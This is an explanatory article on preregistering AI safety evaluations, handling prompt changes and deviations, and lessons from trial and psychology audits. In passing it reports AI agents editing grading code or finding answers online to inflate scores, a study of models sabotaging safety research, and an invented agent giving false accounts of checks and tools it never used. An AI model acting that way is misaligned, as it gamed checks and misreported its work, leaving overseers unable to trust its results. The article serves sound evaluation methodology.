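# Handling protocol deviations and prompt changes in preregistered AI safety evaluations

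## What a preregistered AI safety evaluation fixes in advance

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and so do independent researchers and government institutes. One such institute, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage.

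A preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's questions, methods and analysis that researchers make before they know the results. The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* explains that "pre" means the plan comes before anyone examines the data, and "registration" means a website such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) stores the plan in a form that nobody can alter later. Evaluations seldom run exactly as planned. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the evaluators did or reported.

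### The parts of an evaluation

The evaluation tests a model snapshot, which is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. A product name is not specific enough, because a company can change the model behind the name. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which may differ from the version customers later used.

The model reads a system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as whom it works for and which tools it has, and a task prompt, which sets the job. If it works as an agent, using tools over many steps, it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's tool requests, returns the output and asks for the next step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions can come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider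 at once, so it takes some effort to work out exactly what an agent read. A registered prompt may be only part of what the agent read.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each next piece of text. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes outputs more varied. Even at a temperature of zero, two runs can differ because the way a provider batches requests can change the output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

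A scenario is a situation that the evaluators put to the model, and a transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did in that scenario. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each output. The analysis turns the scores into an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, and a decision rule turns the estimate into a verdict.

### An invented evaluation of 400 scenarios

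In an invented evaluation, an agent does office work for a user: it looks up records, edits files, sends messages and then tells the user what it did. The evaluators have written 400 scenarios and will run each one once. Their primary outcome, the result that the plan names as deciding the main question, is the share of scenarios in which the agent gives its user a false account of what it did, for instance by claiming to have run a check that it skipped. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked a real form of this behaviour, deceiving users about tool use, as one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models.

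| Part | What the invented plan fixes |
| --- | --- |
| Model snapshot | One version, with its exact identifier |
| Prompts | The system prompt and all task prompts, word for word |
| Scaffold | The version of the code, the tools, the limit on steps |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and maximum output length |
| Scenarios | All 400, each run once |
| Grader | A second model, with its version and grading instructions |
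| Analysis | False accounts divided by 400, with a one-sided exact 95% upper confidence bound |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the bound is below 5% |

The upper bound is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 5% of the time. Twelve false accounts in 400 scenarios give a bound of about 4.8%, and thirteen give about 5.1%, so the model passes with at most 12. That is an observed rate of 3%, well under the 5% in the rule, because 400 scenarios leave considerable uncertainty about the true rate. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would pass about 3.6% of the time. A model with a true rate of 3%, which is within the limit, would still fail in roughly four evaluations out of ten.

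*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of harmful omissions in models' medical answers, includes a rule of this kind. One of its hypotheses required the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval on a harm score to be at most 0.5.

### How much evaluators lock

The invented plan fixes everything, which is stricter than some real practice. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes close, though it concerns physics and not safety. It put the verbatim prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into a single file before generating any data. Its software compared the model identifier returned by every call with the registered one and stopped if they differed.

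In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI includes the risk model, tasks, scoring protocol, analysis, expected headline statements and guidelines for tuning prompts in its preregistration. It settles the final prompts, setup and sampling settings only after it gets access to the model. This makes sense for a capability test, because the evaluators want to know the most that a model can do, and a poorly written prompt can make it look less capable than it is.

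The same latitude doesn't suit the invented evaluation, which measures how often an agent misreports under set conditions. Anyone who can reword the prompt after looking at results can push that rate up or down. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem at UK AISI when they studied, in *Propensity Inference*, what makes models take actions that people would disapprove of. Their first test environments typically produced no such actions, so they modified the environments until some appeared. Suppose researchers do that with a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement, and then remove the threat. The bad behaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat itself had no effect, because they tuned everything else to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by trying each modification on randomly drawn conditions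 and models. Researchers testing tendencies should therefore record the exact prompts before the runs that count.

### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis is one the researchers fixed in advance, and readers can rely on its stated error rates. An exploratory analysis is one they chose or changed after seeing data, and it can suggest a finding but not test it.

A model with a true rate of 5% has a 3.6% chance of passing the invented evaluation. If the evaluators ran all 400 scenarios five times and reported only the best set, the chance would rise to about 17%, and readers could not detect the extra runs from the published numbers. Choosing afterwards which scenarios to discard or which grader to trust also raises the chance of passing, though it is harder to calculate by how much.

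An amendment is a dated change to the registered plan, recorded before the researchers collect or see the data it affects. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave in use by having it answer real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking. After the release, they improved their simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. That timing makes the change an amendment, even though the new forecasts came after the release.

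After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the registered figures for the rival methods. Each correction made the team's own method look worse. In the comparison with OpenAI's existing tests, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the new method were no better) rose from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still under the customary 0.05, but Williams and colleagues write that nobody should describe the result as confirmatory. They are right to be strict, even about corrections that any reader would accept, because knowing the outcomes can unintentionally affect how hard people look for errors and when they stop.

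Researchers can still change a preregistered plan. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit organisation that runs OSF, says that until they begin to analyse the data, they may file a new version that links to the old one and gives the reasons for the change. After that, it advises them to report the original analysis as well and to label the new one exploratory, with exceptions for a plan that turns out to be unworkable.

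A preregistration lets other people see what the researchers changed. Järviniemi and colleagues had promised to test three models but dropped them as too expensive, and they altered two details of their statistics. An appendix lists these changes beside the original wording, so readers can judge that they matter little. A deviation in *IatroBench* mattered more. The registered rule excluded empty outputs, but the main analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a harm score of 4. Few readers would have known about this choice without the registration. The paper's table of deviations also reports that, under the registered rule, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not.

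### Why plans change more often than in trials with people

Mid-study prompt corrections, repeated runs, and model version changes cause particular difficulty. All three happen more easily with AI systems than with human participants.

One reason to fix the plan in advance is that AI evaluations are cheap and quick to rerun. An evaluator who dislikes the first results can rerun 400 scenarios in an afternoon, while a medical researcher cannot recruit the patients again so easily. Some economists think registering an experiment is hardly worth the trouble when running it takes a dollar and thirty seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that a registered plan now has to do this instead. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, because cheap reruns let other people repeat the published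 version of an experiment but do not reveal how many unpublished versions came before it.

Evaluators also have less control over what they test than drug researchers, who can store the batch used in a trial. An evaluator usually reaches a model through its provider's servers, and the provider can update the model without changing its name. Even without an update, the model can behave differently if the provider compresses it to save computing power or misconfigures the software that runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such faults are hard to detect from overall scores.

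Defects in the test itself can go unnoticed in the same way. A model given a nonsensical question will usually answer it rather than complain, as a person often would, and the grader will score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' transcripts and collected published cases of misleading scores. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers online or edited the code that graded them. Others were too low. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some tests faulty tool use accounted for half or more of the failures. Evaluators therefore tend to discover a broken prompt by reading results, which can then bias their choice of remedy.

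### A wrong decision can err either way

Suppose the grader in the invented evaluation finds 15 false accounts, three more than the limit for passing. An evaluator reads the transcripts and notices that some prompts promise the agent a calendar tool that the scaffold never supplied, and that in four of these scenarios the agent reported using it. The evaluator corrects the prompts and reruns those scenarios, the four false accounts disappear, and the model passes with 11. If the prompt had just confused the agent, the correction removed a false alarm. But tools also go missing in real offices, and if the agent tends to bluff when they do, the correction made a dangerous model look safe and it would have been better to leave the prompts alone.

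Leaving broken prompts unchanged can be just as wrong. Suppose instead that the first count is 11 false accounts, a pass, but that in 60 scenarios a missing file stopped the agent before it could do anything, so it had nothing to misreport. Eleven false accounts in the 340 working scenarios would put the upper bound at about 5.3%, and the model would fail. Keeping the broken prompts would therefore make a dangerous model look safe. In the calendar case, keeping them might have made a safe model look dangerous, which can delay a useful system and lead engineers to look for a fault that does not exist.

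### Who preregisters now

UK AISI has described preregistration as its procedure and published a large preregistered study, in which Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The International Network's guidance, written for outside evaluators and dated July 2026, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Its definition, which closely follows UK AISI's, is that evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model. Neither definition mentions a public registry. A plan kept inside an institute can constrain the people who wrote it, but outside readers can't compare it with the final report. The guidance also sets aside tests of tendencies and tests of agents as separate topics, and the invented evaluation is both kinds of test.

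So far, individual research teams decide whether to register their evaluations publicly. Williams and colleagues used OSF, as did *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds affect measured safety. That study discarded the results of an engineering pilot (trial runs to check that the software worked) and disclosed that some earlier exploratory tests had shaped its hypotheses, which made the later results less surprising. Vaccaro has published a template for preregistration plans. After finding no generally established method for conducting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues published *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol that includes a template. Because so few AI evaluations have been registered, most of the evidence on how researchers depart from their plans comes from clinical trial registries and psychology.

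## What audits of trials and psychology studies found about undeclared changes

Leading medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005. Researchers have since compared registered plans with published papers and found that authors often change their outcomes without telling the reader. Psychology journals started to reward preregistration around 2015, and audits of the early studies found the same practice.

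### Why trials register their outcomes

Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than the registered ones, or changing which outcomes are primary, without saying so. For instance, a team might demote a disappointing primary outcome to secondary and promote a secondary outcome that came out well. Researchers who do this after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective, because a clinical trial usually measures many things about each patient, often on several dates. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the customary threshold of p < 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant.

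Trial registries exist to expose undeclared changes. Before a trial begins, researchers enter the outcomes they plan to measure on a public website, which dates the entry. In *COMPare* (2019), an audit of trial reports, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues credit the spread of registries mainly to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which announced in 2005 that its member journals would not consider unregistered trials. The United States and other jurisdictions also require registration by law.

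Separate rules cover what authors should tell readers when they depart from the registered plan. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996. Under its 2010 version, authors were expected to define their planned outcomes completely and to report and explain any change to them after the trial began. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced that version. Authors should now report and explain important changes to the trial as a whole, including any outcomes or analyses that they had not specified in advance. The word "important" leaves them some discretion over other kinds of change. They should also give four details about each planned outcome: the measurement variable (such as systolic blood pressure), the analysis metric (such as change since the start of the trial), the method of aggregation (such as the median) and the time point.

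CONSORT allows changes, and the accompanying *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives ordinary reasons for them, such as new evidence from other studies, funding problems and slow recruitment. In one example, a trial's primary outcome was death from any cause. A monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, which left the trial too small to give an answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease. The board had seen only masked data, which did not reveal how the treatment groups compared, so nobody could have chosen the new outcome to favor the treatment. Authors should report when they made each change, because a change made after seeing unmasked data is much harder to trust.

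Many authors haven't reported such changes. The same document cites a comparison of 102 trial reports with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome. In a second comparison, of 48 trials, 40% had done so. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

### COMPare's check of 67 trials

The COMPare team at the University of Oxford reviewed all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

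For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (the full plan) dated before the trial began, or a later one with a log of changes that revealed the original outcomes. Only 29 trials had a public protocol of this kind. For the others, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the trial began. The researcher searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and any new ones. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior member of the team repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours.

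COMPare counted a change as an error only if the authors did not declare it in the paper. A team could therefore replace its primary outcome and still get a perfect score by declaring the switch. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons for a change were good.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
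| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 23 of 58 (40%) |

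Authors declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added. 58 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy, and the team sent the journal a correction letter about each. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish the letters it accepted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes and published none of the letters.

The 87% includes any trial that left out even one secondary outcome. Fewer trials, 13 (19%), failed to report a primary outcome as planned. The average of 5.4 new outcomes depends on how outcomes are counted. Under its reading of CONSORT, COMPare counted the same measure on different dates as separate outcomes. One *BMJ* trial reported depression and anxiety scores on unregistered dates, which added 21 new outcomes. The trialists complained that such counting exaggerated the problem. They have a point about the average, since the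 21 outcomes were repeated readings of the same scales. But the rule is sensible, because researchers who can choose among six follow-up dates after seeing the results have six chances to find a favorable result.

At the end of their own study, Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes that were not in their original protocol, and they declared both additions in the paper. One was the share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which they added to compare their results with earlier audits. The other was the share with a public protocol from before the trial, which they added because some editors had argued that protocols were more reliable than registries. They also reported two coding mistakes among the 756 discrepancies, both of which were found because they had put their coding sheets online.

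### What editors and trialists objected

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a long critique of COMPare. They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that advance specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They thought COMPare assumed that researchers could design a trial perfectly from the start. The editors are right that plans can be wrong, but both CONSORT and COMPare's coding rule allow for that. Under COMPare's rule, a team that found a fault in its planned outcome only had to tell the reader.

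Their complaint that registry entries were outdated, vague or erroneous is stronger. One group of trialists wrote that COMPare was catching people who had merely left something out of a form. Goldacre and colleagues replied that they had used the registry only when no earlier protocol was public, which was the case for all five *Annals* trials. They added that a trial should not have several different plans at once. For one trial, they had found three sets of outcomes from the same period across two registries and a protocol.

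This answers the editors' criticism of the method, but a difficulty remains. If researchers carelessly leave an outcome they always meant to measure out of the registry entry, COMPare records an undeclared addition even though nobody chose anything after seeing data. The audit therefore counts places where a reader cannot rule out bias, rather than biased results. In most of them, a sentence from the authors would have resolved the question.

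Some editors and trialists said that switching outcomes is harmless if it doesn't change a trial's main conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues concede that misreporting doesn't always change the overall finding, but they reply that earlier audits show it tends to, and that tolerating undeclared changes leaves room for misrepresentation. COMPare did not measure in which direction the switches changed the results, so its own data can't resolve the disagreement.

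Other objections were practical and weaker. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they had no space for every planned outcome, although the published papers included several new outcomes per trial. The *New England Journal*'s editors also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this can take up to seven hours per paper, which few readers can spare. The same editors gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the editors were wrong on all six, once because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the COMPare team put the letters and coding sheets online for anyone to check.

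In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trialists. Only eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said in its defence that it had registered all its reported outcomes before it finalised the data and learned which patients had taken which drug. COMPare answered that researchers should specify outcomes before a trial starts and declare later changes in the paper. The trialists' timing is a good reason to trust their outcomes, because people who don't know the results of a comparison can't tailor an outcome to them. But readers still need the paper to report the change and its date so that they can judge it.

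Three other teams admitted a mistake but misidentified it, saying they should have updated the registry to match the paper. Had they done so, anyone who read only the latest entry would have found no discrepancy.

### Which way the switches go

COMPare's sample was small, but other audits have produced similar results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review in which Jones and colleagues gathered 27 earlier comparisons. In the median comparison, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 17% to 45%. COMPare's lower figure of 19% is not evidence that reporting had improved, because it covers only planned primary outcomes that the authors failed to report properly, while the review also counted new primary outcomes.

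Eight of the 27 comparisons checked whether the switch favoured a statistically significant result, and in half of the trials it did. Jones and colleagues thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything the researchers had measured.

*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a later study in the *BMJ*, gives clearer evidence of the direction of changes, though for a different kind of research. It covers 124 studies that followed treated and untreated patients without assigning treatments at random, all registered within a month of the start. Primary outcomes differed between registry and paper in 60 studies (48%), and the researchers explained the change in only two of the 60. The auditors could assess the direction of the switch in 57 studies. In 44 of these (77%), it favoured statistical significance because the researchers had either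 introduced or promoted a significant primary outcome or demoted a non-significant one.

Some of the 44 will have an innocent explanation, because an outcome added for a good scientific reason will sometimes be significant too. Nobody knows how often that would happen if results played no part in the choice. Still, 77% is high enough to doubt that the typical switch is a clerical error. The figure also leaves out the effect of dropping a primary outcome altogether, which happened in 32 studies, because no one outside the research team can see the missing results.

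Only 30 of the 124 studies (24%) had registered a primary outcome with all four details that CONSORT now asks for. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions* (Song, Jespersen and colleagues) reported that the method of aggregation was the detail most often missing. Without it, a researcher who registers "pain at six months" can later report either the average score or the share of patients who improved by some amount, since both fit the entry.

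*Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* puts vague entries in a separate category, imprecise registration, and doesn't count them as switching. This is fair to the researchers, but a vague entry can then lower the measured rate of switching without making the research more reliable.

According to *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, primary outcomes changed between registry and report in 104 of 212 trials (49%). The trials' authors justified the change in 16 of those 104.

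### Audits of preregistered psychology

Most audits of trials cover outcomes. Psychology preregistrations normally also include the rules for excluding participants and the statistical analysis, so comparing them with the articles can reveal more kinds of change.

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. The auditors excluded eleven, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Two raters then compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis.

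Two studies followed their plans on every point, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed, and nine of these disclosed none of their deviations. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12).

Some deviations were tiny. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it recruited one extra by mistake. Another disclosed that it had excluded four people who had clearly misunderstood the task, although no registered rule covered them, and that including them would not have changed any of the results. The second disclosure is the better model because it also reports the deviation's effect.

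Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the studies' authors and revised 14 of the 162 after hearing back. Some authors said a peer reviewer had asked for the change, and others said they had made an error in the plan. Several had thought a step too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. The field had no agreed rule about what was too small to report, and auditors and authors still disagreed over eight assessments at the end.

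The result of 24 out of 27 does not describe psychology today, because the sample comes from one journal in the first years of the practice. The audit also did not measure whether any deviation affected a conclusion. It may have missed deviations in some studies, since the raters recorded none when a plan was too vague for them to tell whether the authors had departed from it, and a vague plan could therefore score better than a precise one.

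*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. Researchers left out a registered hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added one in 57%, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18%. All 459 had won a prize or earned a badge for preregistration, according to a summary of van den Akker's thesis from IOPS, a Dutch graduate school, so these researchers were unlikely to be the least careful in the field. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies in more detail and also found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Researchers followed their plans most closely in how they measured their variables.

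It is less clear whether preregistration helps when researchers depart from their plans this often. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) summarises a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz in which 64% of results in preregistered psychology articles were positive, against 79% in others. The gap could arise because registered plans limit selective reporting, or because researchers who preregister differ from those who don't. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) reports a negligible difference, and more than two-thirds of the preregistered studies in its sample contained a hypothesis missing from the plan.

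The number of deviations is also a poor measure of a study's quality. In *Examining the restrictiveness of the PRP-QUANT Template*, Lakens (2024), who handled the peer review of a proposed audit, objected that its scoring treated perfect adherence as the ideal. He pointed out that researchers often write a plan before they have fully tested their measures, and that a deviation can improve the study. A reviewer of the same proposal suggested distinguishing additive deviations, in which researchers do something the plan did not mention, from modifying ones, in which they replace something it specified. An audit that counts both kinds together can make a study with five extra, clearly labelled analyses look worse than one that replaced its main test without disclosing it.

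### What applies to AI evaluations

For AI evaluation, the reasons changes went unnoticed in medicine and psychology are more useful than the percentages. AI evaluation has different methods and incentives, so the percentages don't show how often AI evaluators depart from their plans.

One is vague wording. In the invented evaluation of 400 scenarios, the four CONSORT details would be the grader's verdict on whether the agent's account is false, one verdict for each run, the proportion of runs with a false account, and the agent's final message as the time point. Suppose the plan instead promises only to measure "honesty about completed work". The grader finds a false account in 12 final messages. In four other scenarios, the agent gives a false progress report halfway through and corrects it in its final message. The model passes if the evaluators report 12 and fails if they report 16, and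 the plan allows either count.

Nobody had looked for the undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials, even though the papers had gone through editing at five of the most prominent medical journals and most of the trials had a public registry entry. The changes came to light only after a team spent hours checking each paper against its registration. Evaluators who list their own changes save others most of that work.

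The psychology audits also suggest checking exclusion rules and analyses first, because these caused the most problems. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of an exclusion rule is the treatment of invalid outputs, which are outputs that the grader cannot score under the registered rules. The most consequential deviation in *IatroBench* involved how invalid outputs were treated.

The invented evaluation lacks one safeguard that the mortality trial had. The trial's monitoring board could see total deaths without learning whether the treatment worked, because that depended on the difference between two groups. The invented evaluation has only one group, and its result is the total number of false accounts, so anyone who has seen that total can no longer make a blind change. The evaluators can still look at things that reveal little about the outcome, such as how many runs crashed.

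The largest difference is that a prompt is part of the instrument, like the wording of a questionnaire, so when evaluators change it, the model produces new data. They can't recover what the model would have done under the registered prompt by analysing those data differently. A trial team that switches outcomes is choosing among measurements it has already taken from the same patients, so it can usually still report the original outcome as well.

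An audit of outcomes alone would miss such a change. Suppose the evaluators reword the system prompt halfway through the 400 scenarios. The grader finds 10 false accounts in the first 200 and 2 in the second 200. The total is 12, so the model passes. The evaluators have reported the registered outcome with the registered denominator and decision rule, and under COMPare's method the outcome would count as correctly reported. But if the false accounts had continued at the earlier rate, there would have been about 20, and the model would have failed. The 3% in the report is an average over two different tests. An auditor would have to compare the registered prompts with the ones the model received to discover this.

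## How much the wording of a prompt can change a result

Prompt sensitivity is how far a model's measured behaviour changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. When it is high, evaluators who reword a prompt partway through a study may unintentionally change the result. Rewording a prompt and rerunning the test can mislead even when sensitivity is zero, because each new attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

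### The forking-paths argument

A researcher who runs twenty tests and reports only the best one will often report an effect that isn't real. In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem if the data influenced the choice of test. They called this the garden of forking paths, because the researcher could reasonably have made different choices at many points. Vaccaro applies the argument to experiments on AI agents, where those choices include the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for interpreting the output.

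The invented evaluation has a 3.6% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true rate is 5%. This means that if the evaluators repeated the whole procedure a thousand times on such a model, about 36 repetitions would end in a pass. That figure is correct only if they would have applied the same rules every time.

Suppose the grading instructions don't cover an agent that writes "all checks should pass" without having run any. The grader counts five such cases as false accounts, along with ten clear ones, and the total of 15 means the model fails. The evaluators read the five, decide that a prediction is not a report, and exclude them, so the model passes with 10. Their reason is respectable, but if the grader had found five clear cases and five doubtful ones, the model would have passed anyway and they would probably never have looked. Reviewing doubtful cases only when the model fails turns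 some failures into passes and never the reverse, so the real chance of passing a bad model is above 3.6%, even though nobody tried a second analysis.

The same thing happens with prompts, except that the evaluators collect new data. Suppose they see 15 false accounts, reread the system prompt, find it ambiguous, rewrite it and run all 400 scenarios again. They would not have reread it if they had seen 9. If the model's true rate is 5% under both wordings, it has a 3.6% chance of passing the first run and a 3.5% chance (96.4% of 3.6%) of failing the first and passing the second, or about 7% in total. The published report would describe one prompt and one set of results.

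Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, use the term PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for adjusting prompts until they give the expected answer. Their paper is an opinion piece with no measurements, mainly about using language models to analyse data, which they advise against. They recommend that researchers who do it anyway preregister their prompts and document later changes. The forking-paths argument supports this advice for honest researchers too, because the error rate rises even when nobody is aiming for a particular result.

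### The arithmetic of trying several prompts

Let *a* be the chance that a bad model passes with any one prompt. If the results for *k* prompts are independent, the chance that it fails with all of them is (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance that it passes with at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

| Independent prompts | Chance of a false pass if *a* = 5% | Chance in the invented evaluation (*a* = 3.6%) |
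| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% |

These figures are too high for most real cases, because different wordings of a prompt seldom give independent results. The evaluators test every version on the same model in the same 400 scenarios. A scenario that leads the agent to bluff under one wording will often do so under another, so a model that fails with the first prompt is likely to fail with the second. If every wording gave the same count, twenty attempts would be no better than one. If the results for five prompts follow a bell curve, the 23% in the table falls to about 17% when each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 12% when the correlation is 0.8.

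Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Depending on the model and the form, between 4% and 20% of the requests drew an unsafe answer. Between 12% and 28% drew an unsafe answer in at least one form, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if the five forms had failed independently, so failures were correlated across wordings. Some of this overlap may come from the method, since the researchers made three of the four new forms with the same translation software.

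The formula also assumes that wording doesn't affect the model's true rate. If it does, a single rewording can raise the chance of passing more than many repeated attempts would. For example, a model whose rate is 5% under the registered prompt and 3% under a new one has a 58% chance of passing with the new one, which is more than it would get from twenty independent attempts at 5%. Experiments are needed to find out how often a rewording has an effect this large.

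### Running every combination

Researchers can study forking paths by listing the reasonable options at each choice, running every combination, and plotting the results from smallest to largest. This plot is called a specification curve.

Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. Vaccaro scored each combination on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero, where the model's estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have picked three models from different companies that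 all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as proof that the effect was robust.

Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative, and it does not measure prompt sensitivity, because the combinations differ in much more than wording. A different question or a weaker model could change the index even if wording had no effect. The extremes are also a poor guide to prompt sensitivity, because the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy numbers will be far apart even when most are close together. The simulation does show that a reader can't judge a result from one combination without knowing who chose that combination and when.

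A second specification curve gave more reassuring results. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, studied models that stand in for survey respondents, for example by answering as a Democrat or a Republican would. They defined 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of worked examples. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. The expected difference between the parties appeared in 95% of the specifications on two questions and in 83% on the third. Question framing mattered most on gun control, where it accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers, compared with 6.5% for the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

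So the direction of this effect stayed the same under most changes of prompt. Its size was less reliable. On the well-posed questions, the gap between the simulated parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real voters. A safety evaluation with a pass mark needs a reliable estimate of size. The invented agent is already known to give false accounts sometimes, and the verdict depends on whether it does so in 3% of scenarios or 6%.

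### Wrong conclusions from labels that models produced

The most extensive measurements concern models that label data, as graders do. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. In one task, the labeller decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto leans left or right on economics. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels.

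The risk of reaching a different conclusion from the one the human labels supported was about 31% with the best models and about 50% with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Someone who wanted to produce a false effect could nearly always do so, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

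When Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, that figure fell to 69.7%. This is another sign that different prompts and models tend to make errors on the same hypotheses. Those seven models produced a false positive about 27% of the time on average, and each was run with at least five prompts. If the 35 or more combinations of model and prompt had erred independently, almost every hypothesis would have had at least one false positive.

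In their regression predicting which conclusions would be wrong, prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. This does not show that wording is unimportant. "Prompt design" covered only whether the prompt contained worked examples and how detailed it was, so the regression did not measure the effect of paraphrasing. The regression also held labelling accuracy constant, and the researchers acknowledge that a better prompt would help mainly by raising accuracy.

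Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold of significance, where the false positive rate was nearly 70%. This is partly because, if the human labels give a p-value of 0.051, changing a few labels is enough to push it below 0.05. Similarly, in the invented evaluation, the result of a single scenario can determine whether a model near the limit passes.

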